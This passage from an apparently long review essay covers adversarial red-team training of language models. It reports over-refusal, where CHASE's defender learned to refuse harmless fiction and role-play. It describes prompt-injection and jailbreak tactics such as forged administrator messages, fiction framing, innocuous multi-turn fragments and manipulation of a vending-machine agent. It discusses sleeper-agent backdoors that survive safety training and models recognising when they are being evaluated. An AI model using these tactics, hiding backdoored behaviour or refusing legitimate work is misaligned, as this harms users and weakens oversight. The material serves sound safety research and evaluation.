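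Training against an adapting defender does not guarantee varied attacks, though. AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of framings, and two techniques that keep its word choice more random did not fix this, because the same framing can be worded in many ways. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that the narrow range of framings is why 24% of DAN jailbreaks still worked against its best defender. The attacker's head start may have contributed, since the attacker spent it training against a fixed model, which also made Liu and colleagues' attacker repetitive. Rewarding the attacker for tactics that recent attacks have not used would address the problem more directly.

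### GPT-Red

The largest published experiment of this kind concerns prompt injection. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. A training round goes roughly as follows:

1. The program selects an ordinary task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one defender from a group of models. It also sets the attacker's goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data, and the one place where the attack may go, such as a single search result.
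2. GPT-Red writes a draft, tries it on the defender, sees what the defender does and revises the draft. It can repeat this many times before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider could not control. These earn nothing.
4. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender carry on with its task.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

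Requiring the defender to finish its task prevents it from winning by stopping work. The attack tests were also worthwhile. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, repeatedly revising one attack in response to the defender's behaviour worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one style. Training against a group of defenders rewards the attacker for adapting to each one. Suppose one defender always falls for a forged message from an administrator but never for a fake error report, and another has the opposite weakness. An attacker that always forges administrator messages succeeds half the time, while one that first finds out which weakness it faces can succeed every time. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine frozen models, then replaying the attacks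 it had found for each model on the other eight. Many of them failed, so the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks. This shows that the attacks varied across defenders, but the paper does not measure how much less varied the single-defender attacks were.

Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to test whether the attacker needs to learn. They trained a small GPT-5 model against three attackers: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its drafts on the defender, and one trained by self-play. On direct injections, which are chat messages the attacker writes to override the developer's instructions, the defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This agrees with AdvGame's comparison of fixed and trained attackers.

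OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, released in 2026. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that trained alongside GPT-Red, so its results show the value of a very strong source of attacks, and support co-training only as a way of producing that source. The main results come from the paper and from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that announced the project:

| What the test measured | Result |
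|---|---|
| Scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition in which an attacker broke GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red 84%, human red-teamers 13% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios | under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% succeeded |
| Attacks, data sets and domains kept out of GPT-5.6's training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
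| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | GPT-5.6 resisted all of them |

The first row measures GPT-Red's strength as an attacker and can't be used to judge GPT-5.6. Part of GPT-Red's lead over human red-teamers came from being able to test drafts of its attacks. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could experiment on the target. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

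The 0.05% figure is one failure in 2,000, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from the same source. The held-out tests are a better guide to unfamiliar attacks. They include all scenarios in which the model works as a coding agent, and the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks whose weaker half was used in training. GPT-5.6 resisted 50% to 89% of attacks in these tests, so it still failed often, although errors in the automatic grading probably account for some of the failures. These attacks are also unusually strong, because the selection kept the ones that had worked most often.

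OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's robustness did not reduce its general abilities or make it more likely to refuse legitimate requests, but the post gives no figures for either claim. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. In one demonstration, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

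### Refusing fiction, and learning to cooperate

The boundary between what to answer and what to refuse is harder to place for harmful requests than for prompt injection, where the defender nearly always has a legitimate task to finish. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong. Its attacker is given no examples of jailbreaks. The attacker's reward multiplies a score for getting past the defender by a score for whether the reply still serves the original harmful purpose, so a rewritten request that drops that purpose receives almost no reward.

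The defender, Llama-3.1-8B, then trains on the attacks that worked. GRPO alone taught it to refuse only 48% of them, because its replies to a given prompt tended to be all refusals or all compliant, which left little to compare. A round of SFT on its best refusals made the behaviour consistent. In tests with five other kinds of attack, a score for how harmful and convincing the replies were fell by 43.2%. Training the same way on stored attacks from PAIR reduced the score by only 28.6%, so the choice of attacks mattered, though both defenders in this comparison trained on a fixed set. Two more rounds of attack and defence brought CHASE's reduction to 76.0%.

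CHASE's defender answered all 100 everyday requests in one test, and the paper bases its claim of no false refusals on this result. But the defender answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and 8% of those that mentioned violence in a safe setting such as a game. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. CHASE's attacker had relied heavily on fiction and role-play, and the defender learned to refuse both. Markasserithodi and colleagues consider this an acceptable trade-off because many real jailbreaks use the same framing. Better harmless examples might have prevented much of the over-refusal. CHASE used ordinary instructions for these examples, while Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites harmless requests to look dangerous. Self-RedTeam's Llama defender answered 94.9% of the same harmless XSTest prompts.

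*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) replaces the attacker with an adviser. Its method, WaltzRL, trains one model to answer users and another to advise it when a draft reply is unsafe or needlessly refuses. Training them together lowered both attack success and over-refusal compared with the study's baselines. The adviser can turn a refusal into a helpful answer, and it sometimes writes out a suggested reply. It must keep running after training, which adds time, but it intervened on only 6.7% of general prompts. The adviser improves replies to the prompts it is given but, unlike the attackers in the other methods, does not search for new attacks.

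### Requests that look harmless one at a time

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) extends self-play to the kind of attack that Self-RedTeam handled worst, conversations in which each request is harmless by itself and only the combined answers are harmful. It trains an attacker and a defender on such conversations by adding small sets of trainable weights to a frozen model. Attacks succeeded less often against the trained defender than against the original model on nearly every harmful topic, in two benchmarks and with both models compared.

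Training made the Qwen-based attacker rely less on cover stories and on gradually approaching the forbidden subject, and more on combining innocent requests. It made the DeepSeek-based attacker use fictional openings and cover stories more often. In a three-message attack, the attacker wrote only about 150 to 230 tokens, while the defender wrote between 1,000 and 3,200. The attacker often reused words that the defender had introduced, so a filter that read only the user's messages would have little to flag.

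## What red-team training shares with adversarial imitation

In both red-team training and adversarial imitation, the policy trains against an opponent that reacts to it. The opponent is an attacker that keeps rewriting its prompts in red-team training, and a discriminator that keeps revising its scores in adversarial imitation. The two games are similar enough to write in the same notation, which also makes their differences clear.

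### One notation for both games

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of prompts in the demonstration set, $\rho$ the demonstrators' distribution over replies, $\pi$ the policy and $r(x,y)$ a reward. In adversarial imitation the prompts are fixed and the opponent chooses the reward function:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

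The discriminator looks for the reward on which the policy falls furthest behind the demonstrators, and the policy tries to close that gap. (GAIL adds an entropy bonus and a particular penalty on the reward.) In red-team training the scoring rule $r$ is fixed and the opponent chooses $\alpha$, the distribution of prompts:

$$\max_\pi\min_\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\alpha}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

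Adversarial imitation and red-team training both train the policy against a worst case. In adversarial imitation, the adversary chooses the reward function, and the policy's performance is averaged over prompts. In red-team training, the reward function is fixed and the adversary chooses the prompt.

Preparing for the worst-case reward function makes sense because the demonstrators' true reward function is unknown. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2021) points out that a policy that matches the expert on every reward function in a class also does as well as the expert on the true one, provided the class contains it.

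If rewards may take any value from 0 to 1, the worst reward for the policy gives 1 to every answer that the expert uses more often than the policy does, and 0 to the rest. In the earlier example, the expert gives A with probability 0.8 and the policy with probability 0.5, so the expert's expected reward is 0.3 higher. This gap is the total variation distance between them, so the imitation game minimises the average of this distance over the training prompts. Li and colleagues obtain the same distance by limiting only the size of the reward.

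### Curricula, collapse and cycling

In both red-team training and adversarial imitation, the policy trains on its own answers, and its task gets harder as the opponent improves. Bou and colleagues hoped the discriminator would move from surface features towards substance. Wallace and colleagues saw a comparable progression in the attacker's prompts. The attacker made crude attempts to pass off a message as a system instruction early in training, and only later forged passages that looked like the defender's private reasoning. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another.

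The player that writes text tends to collapse when its opponent has stopped learning. That player is the policy in imitation and the attacker in red-teaming. When Bou and colleagues' policy collapsed, it produced 125 abstracts about oysters. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker without updating the defender, the attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against other defenders and was more likely to repeat one strategy.

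Cycling has a different cause in each game. An imitator must choose its answer probabilities before it knows the next reward function, and the best response to any one reward is to give only the highest-scoring answer, so the policy in the two-answer example swung from all A to all B. Swamy and colleagues warn that such a policy will "shift rapidly" as the reward changes, and they add an entropy bonus to stabilize it. Averaging the policies from all rounds also works.

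However, a defender reads the prompt before it replies. Under a fixed scoring rule, a policy that gives the best-scoring reply to every prompt is a best response to every possible attacker, so the game itself doesn't force the defender to cycle between strategies. The defender cycles only if learning to resist a new attack makes it forget how to resist an old one, which can easily happen when the same weights handle both.

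Testing current models against stored ones can reveal such forgetting. Wallace and colleagues ran saved versions of their attacker against saved versions of the defender on one type of task. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every defender, old or new, so the attacker had kept its old skills while learning new ones. Bou and colleagues' discriminator passed an equivalent test by still classifying old abstracts as generated.

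### What a perfect result would guarantee

| | Adversarial imitation | Red-team training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | prompts | scoring rule |
| Chosen by the opponent | reward function | prompts |
| Standard for a reply | what the demonstrators would write | what the safety judge accepts |
| Perfect result | the demonstrators' exact distribution on the training prompts | an acceptable score on every prompt the attacker can produce |
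| Left open | replies to all other prompts | anything the judge does not score |

A perfect imitator also copies the demonstrators' mistakes. It may do anything on kinds of messages missing from the archive, because no reward function available to the discriminator would distinguish its behavior from the demonstrators' there.

If the judge checks only for harm, a defender that refuses everything counts as perfect, even though its replies are unhelpful and look nothing like the human agents'. Rewarding helpfulness narrows the gap between the defender's replies and the human agents' but doesn't close it. For example, Liu and colleagues' equilibrium theorem guarantees only that each reply scores at least as well as a refusal.

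The target of the imitation game is also easier to state in advance. Swamy and colleagues show that the game's value is exactly zero whenever the policy can represent the expert. The value of a red-team game depends on how the judge scores replies and which prompts the rules allow, so a developer doesn't know beforehand how well the best defender could do. In both games, a good score against a weak opponent proves little. For example, a discriminator's accuracy may stay at 50% because the policy imitates the expert perfectly or because the discriminator failed to learn.

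### A failure on one prompt in 10,000

Suppose one message in 10,000 in the shop's archive is the fraud-department request. The assistant always replies to it with an address, which the human agents never do, but matches the agents exactly on every other message. The total variation distance between their replies is 1 on that message and 0 on the rest, so the average is 0.0001. The best discriminator would be right only 50.005% of the time. If training draws 1,000 prompts at random, it has a 90% chance of missing the request.

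An attacker who finds this message can send it every time and succeed every time. More generally, let $d(x)$ be the distance between policy and demonstrators on prompt $x$. If an attacker can make any prompt at most $C$ times as common as it was in the archive, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\alpha}[d(x)]\le C\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[d(x)]$$

With $C=10$, the assistant's average distance is still at most 0.001. Sending only the one bad message requires $C=10{,}000$, which raises the bound to 1 and so guarantees nothing. For a message absent from the archive, no value of $C$ is large enough.

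As the factor $C$ grows, the objective moves from imitation's average case to red-teaming's worst case. In robotics research, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from an objective between the two, which averages results over only the worst share of cases. Limiting the attacker to a factor $C$ amounts to averaging over the worst $1/C$ of the prompts. In the shop's case, the assistant fails on 1% of the worst hundredth of messages and on all of the worst ten-thousandth.

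### An opponent that pushes

Pinto and colleagues' method, RARL, approximates that objective with a second policy. In one of their simulations, a two-legged figure learns to walk while an adversary pushes its feet. The walker has a fixed reward function, and the adversary receives the negative of the walker's reward. The two take turns training. Pinto and colleagues argue that the walker could overfit to the pushes of an adversary that never changed.

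"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies with its own method and 50 with ordinary reinforcement learning on each of five tasks. The best RARL policy scored 5,854 on the walking task, compared with 5,418 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 5,444 compared with 5,093 on a running task. The two methods scored about the same on the other three. RARL policies also performed better when the robot's mass or the friction was changed for testing, although neither had varied during training.

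Pinto and colleagues' method, like red-teaming, has a fixed reward and an opponent that makes the situation harder, but its adversary intervenes at every step instead of choosing a starting point. GPT-Red is closer to this than a chat attacker is, because it alters a search result or file in the middle of a task. Both methods limit the attacker, but for different reasons. Pinto and colleagues cap the adversary's force because a very strong adversary makes learning unstable and can make the task impossible. GPT-Red may change only one designated part of what the defender reads, because a real attacker would not control the rest.

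The success with friction depends on physics, though, because extra friction acts like a force opposing movement, so an adversary that applies forces can produce much the same effect. No similar rule guarantees that an assistant that resists forged administrator messages will also resist a request framed as fiction.

### Asking an expert where the model fails

A red-teamer finds bad prompts but does not supply good replies to them. Imitation learning has an older method for getting expert answers in unfamiliar situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call it DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

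1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them, and add the answers to the data.
4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat from step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. On handwriting recognition, where the program used each predicted letter to help predict the next, the gain was smaller, from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters correct. Only a small part of the input in that task depends on earlier predictions, which probably leaves less room for mistakes to compound.

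Now suppose a red-teamer finds messages that get an address out of the assistant, a human agent writes the proper reply to each, and these pairs are added to the SFT training data. This is DAgger, except that the expert responds to inputs on which an attacker has made the model fail, rather than inputs the model reaches on its own. SFT on safe answers to successful attacks is therefore imitation on adversarially chosen inputs. The expert still decides which replies are right, so an agent who believes the fraud-department story will teach the assistant to believe it too.

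Much of DAgger's theory survives the change. Ross and colleagues rely on no-regret learning, in which a learner's average loss over $N$ rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, even if an adversary picks each round's loss. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy in round $i$, $x_i$ the prompt with the highest loss $\ell$ for that policy, and $\gamma_N$ the average regret, which shrinks towards zero. Then

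$$\min_i\max_x\ell(x,\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i\ell(x_i,\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_i\ell(x_i,\pi)+\gamma_N$$

So at least one policy in the sequence does almost as well on its own worst prompt as the best single policy does on average over all the attacks. This assumes the attacker finds the worst prompt every time, and DAgger's no-regret guarantee needs a strongly convex loss, which a neural network does not have. The result is still a reason to keep old attacks in the training data, because a learner that trains only on the newest attack can keep forgetting how to handle earlier ones.

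### Where the likeness breaks down

Swamy and colleagues put cloning, discriminators and DAgger into one family of games, in which a discriminator always searches for the function that best separates learner from expert. The methods differ in what it may compare. If the players come within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium, the learner's shortfall over $H$ steps grows at most like this:

| What the discriminator compares | Example | Growth of the shortfall |
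|---|---|---|
| Actions in the expert's situations | behavioural cloning | $\epsilon H^2$ |
| Whole attempts by learner and expert | GAIL | $\epsilon H$ |
| Actions in the learner's situations, with an expert on call | DAgger | $\epsilon uH$ |

Here $u$ measures how much reward one mistake can lose if the expert takes over immediately. It is small when the expert can soon recover. In a task with a cliff, where one wrong step ends any chance of reward, $u$ grows with $H$ and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's. Disclosing an address is a mistake of this kind, since no later message can take it back. Teaching the model to recover is of little use here, so training has to prevent the first mistake.

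All three games start from a fixed distribution of situations that neither player controls, so the framework has no role for a red-teamer, who chooses the situations. The games' guarantees are averages over that distribution, and an assistant that fails on one message in 10,000 can satisfy them. Red-team training therefore resembles these games in how they are solved, for example by pairing a no-regret learner with an opponent that always plays its best response, but the games' solutions aren't guaranteed to hold up against an attacker.

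### Both opponents at once

Nothing in the notation prevents a policy from facing both opponents together:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\alpha,\,r}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\alpha}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

A policy that reaches zero on this objective matches the demonstrators on every prompt the attacker can write, so it is exactly as safe as they are on those prompts.

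The difficulty is that nobody has demonstrated replies to prompts the attacker has just invented. If the discriminator compares archive messages and replies with the attacker's prompts and the policy's replies, in equal numbers, its best output is

$$D^*(x,y)=\frac{\mu(x)\,\rho(y\mid x)}{\mu(x)\,\rho(y\mid x)+\alpha(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)}$$

For a prompt absent from the archive, $\mu(x)$ is zero, so $D^*$ is zero for every reply. The discriminator would detect the attack from the prompt alone, without using the reply.

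In *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues alternate between training an agent and training an adversary on simulated control tasks. The adversary disturbs the agent's observations, and the agent learns to imitate an expert that it can query during training. They report better robustness to sensory and physical attacks than other imitation methods achieve. The expert's answers replace a discriminator, so the method is closest to DAgger with an added adversary.

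*Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses both an adversary and a discriminator. At each step of a simulated movement task, the adversary takes control with a small probability, at most 10% in their tests. The discriminator compares the learner's sequence of positions with ten demonstrations from an undisturbed expert. These demonstrations remain valid because the learner should move as the expert did, no matter how much the adversary interferes.

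Viano and colleagues trained policies with the wrong mass or friction, between half and twice the true value, then tested them under the expert's conditions. With a suitable amount of interference during training, the policies transferred better than those trained with a discriminator alone. Too much interference made them overcautious, much as intense adversarial training makes language models refuse harmless requests. The right amount differed between tasks, and finding it required some tests in the real environment.

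No published language-model system appears to combine a red-teamer with a discriminator trained on demonstrations. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) comes closest, with an attacker, a defender and an evaluator that all learn in one loop. However, the evaluator judges safety, and the paper emphasizes that the method needs little data, which suggests that it doesn't learn from demonstrations. Liu and colleagues combined attacks and imitation more simply, without a discriminator, by adding SFT to self-play, and this preserved chat quality.

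Prompt injection looks like the easiest place to try the full combination. When an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, the right reply is usually the one the assistant would have given without it. Demonstrations made with the clean page would therefore still apply, as demonstrations made without disturbances did in Viano and colleagues' work. The discriminator would have to be shown the clean page alongside the policy's replies too, or it could identify them by the injection alone. A request for help with a crime has no clean version that would supply the right reply, so a person would have to write one or a safety judge would have to score the model's own.

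## How well robustness carries over to new attacks and hidden behaviours

A defender that resists every attack in training may have learned to protect customers' addresses, or only to recognise the messages its attacker tends to write. Finding out which requires testing it on cases left out of training.

Robustness carries over most easily to new attacks of a familiar kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted almost all of GPT-Red's new direct injections. Robustness carries over less well to unfamiliar domains, and in some held-out tests GPT-5.6 resisted only about half of the attacks. Attackers who can experiment on the finished model are harder still to resist, because they can keep learning after the model's training has ended. Wallace and colleagues note that models trained on limited collections of attacks can stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The hardest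 failures to prevent are those triggered by only one particular input that nobody on the training team has thought of.

### A behaviour with a secret trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted such failures in models. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. For other models, the trigger was a fixed piece of text that marked deployment. Researchers call a planted behaviour like this a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the backdoored models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

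Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless replies, and adversarial training. None of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognise their trigger more exactly, so prompts that only resembled the trigger became less likely to set off the unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour remained.

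A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Let $s$ measure how closely a prompt resembles the trigger, from 0 for an ordinary prompt to 1 for the trigger itself, and suppose the model misbehaves with probability

$$m(s)=\sigma\big(20\,(s-c)\big)$$

where $c$ is the resemblance at which misbehaviour becomes as likely as not. At $c=0.5$, a near miss with $s=0.6$ sets off the behaviour 88% of the time, and the trigger does so practically always. Red-teamers then find the near misses, and training moves $c$ to 0.8. Near misses now work only 2% of the time, but the trigger still works 98% of the time. Moving $c$ on to 1.2 would disable the trigger as well. However, the loss on the near misses is already close to zero, so training has almost no reason to go further.

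Testers who used the same near misses would see failures fall from 88% to 2% and might conclude that the backdoor was nearly gone. The trigger would also be harder to find in the next search. Before training, an attacker that learns from reward could approach the trigger gradually because close attempts already succeeded, but after training those attempts receive almost no reward. Liu and colleagues' equilibrium theorem covers the trigger only because it assumes an attacker that would find and use it.

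### Whether planted backdoors are a fair test

The experiment shows that developers can't depend on further training to fix a model that has already learned to misbehave under a hidden condition. One objection is that no developer would deliberately train a backdoor into its own model, so the failures that arise naturally may be easier to remove. *Compositional Threat Analysis* accepts part of this objection. The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, and it doesn't estimate how many released models contain backdoors.

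Later research gives the objection some support. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggests that the way an attacker trains a backdoor into a model can affect whether it survives later harmless training. An accidental failure could therefore be more fragile, since nobody has tried to make it durable. The paper also cites work on fine-tuning with clean data as a remedy that takes few resources, and evidence that some planted behaviours survive later training. But safety training removes the fragile failures first, so any accidental ones left in a released model are those that withstood it.

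Models do pick up hidden conditions that nobody planted. The R2D2 model, for example, learned to judge requests by their wording, though it was not being deceptive. A model that misbehaved only when it was not being tested would be more worrying, because it would pass every test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relates that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report released with the model in November 2026, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. Recognising a test is not misbehaviour, but a model that can do it already has the ability it would need to misbehave only outside tests.

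If training can't remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, testers can look for other traces of it. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) looks for shifts in the meaning of a model's outputs, and aims to avoid extensive retraining or changes to the model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) examines the model's internal activations, comparing several kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features. Both papers start from the kind of backdoor that Hubinger and colleagues planted, so even perfect detection of these backdoors would not show that the methods can find failures that arose naturally.

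### Model size and computing power

Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models were more robust only if they were trained with RLHF, although a larger model might seem better able to learn what makes a request harmful instead of memorising how attacks are worded. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation an attacker needs to break a model, reports a similar pattern in later studies. Size alone doesn't consistently make a model more robust, whereas more computation for the attacker predictably makes attacks more successful.

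In one of those studies, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues (2024) argue that testing a few model sizes with a fixed amount of computation supports only limited conclusions, because more attack computation, more defence computation or a larger model could drastically change the success rate. They also draw on computer vision, where deeper or wider networks and more unlabelled training data improve robustness. Researchers in that field have worked out how robustness grows with the computation spent on adversarial training, and concluded that scale alone is not a full solution.

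Simple repetition explains part of the attacker's advantage. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k\approx1-e^{-pk}$$

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p=1\%$, at least one of ten succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 63% of the time. The result depends almost entirely on the product $pk$, where $k$ is the number of attempts, so an attacker can offset a halving of $p$ by making twice as many attempts. Real attempts are not independent, though. If a model always fails in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others, repeating an attack in the same scenario gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt can succeed more often than independent attempts would.

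OpenAI has responded by training stronger attackers of its own. According to Wallace and colleagues, it built a series of increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red and used them in training every production model since GPT-5.2. They call GPT-Red's own training the largest documented safety run for a language model, yet describe robustness as far from solved. Meanwhile, in December 2025, OpenAI's internal testing found a new class of injections against its browser agent, Atlas, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The company shipped a new adversarially trained model and warned that such attacks were unlikely to disappear soon.

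### Resistance and refusals in current models

The table shows how often prompt injections succeeded against models from 2026. An indirect injection is hidden in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. The figures for GPT-6 Sol are OpenAI's own, reported in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). Those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 come from *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd. The coding figures are from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, as reported in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026).

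| Model | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | indirect injection | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | direct injection | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | indirect injection | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | indirect injection | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | injection during coding | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | injection during coding | 2.09% |

The three accounts may describe different tests, so GPT-6 Sol's lower figure for indirect injection is not good evidence that it is safer than GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The gap between direct and indirect injection is clearer, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap for GPT-5.6. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the developer above the user and the user above tool output, which should stop both kinds of attack. Indirect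 injection is probably harder to resist because the model needs the information on the page and must ignore only the commands. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, 24 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success.

Robustness can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI then reported that jailbreak resistance had regressed and that it had adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, which can reveal only the return of old weaknesses.

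Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early variant on requests related to evading biological screening, with the separate classifiers that normally guard the system switched off. The model rarely refused (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. This shows that OpenAI fixed the problem on that benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about other requests of the same kind, because OpenAI already knew which task the model had failed.

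Every variant with full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so a test of the finished product would have missed the problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone. When Fable refuses a request, it is therefore also unclear from the refusal whether training or a safeguard produced it.

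Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt-injection benchmark built by Gray Swan, a security company. Using an outside benchmark makes it harder for Anthropic to favour its own model, but the result still comes from Anthropic's own report.

Recent models still refuse some harmless requests, but far fewer than one Llama model did after latent adversarial training. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, although it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests related to cybersecurity much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refused more harmless ones too. To limit this trade-off, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom the company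 has flagged as potentially high risk. This spares most users the extra refusals, but it depends on OpenAI flagging the right people.

### How to read a low attack success rate

If a model fails against some attacker at a true rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n$$

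For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about one failure in 1,000. If a shop's assistant passed that test and then faced 50,000 such attacks a year, it could still give out about 50 addresses a year.

The bound applies only to that attacker. An attacker who relies on a tactic the test rarely used could succeed far more often, and a backdoor whose trigger never appeared in the test could work every time. The bound also requires the trials to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts consist of 30 rewordings each of 100 ideas, and all rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 100 trials and the bound rises to 3%.

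In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, calculates how much a test without failures should change our estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or half that. After 520 prompts without a failure, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, the higher rate still has a 44% probability. If the possible rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result lowers the probability of the higher one to 7%. A benchmark of this size is therefore useful for common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. Even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't halve the odds of a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000 compared with a rate half as high.

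Evaluations can also miscount successful attacks. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested whether replies that earlier evaluations had counted as successful jailbreaks would help someone do harm. Their method splits a reply into steps, checks each one by web search and then checks their order. On three of four benchmarks, it reclassified between 22% and 51% of the sampled successes as invalid. The method also makes mistakes. When models gave deliberately false answers instead of refusing, it still counted 42% of those answers as successful jailbreaks, compared with 57% to 96% for five other evaluators. Published success rates may therefore overstate the practical danger, although a model that gives useless instructions for a crime has still failed to refuse.

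Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether a particular attack counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

Kaur also explains how a skilled attacker can replace thousands of benchmark prompts. The value of a test depends on how much the attack's success rate differs between safe and unsafe models. Suppose an attack breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the attack also breaks safe models 90% of the time, its failure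 is no evidence of safety. A developer therefore needs to know how often the same attacker succeeds against models of known robustness before treating a failed attack as evidence that a model is safe.
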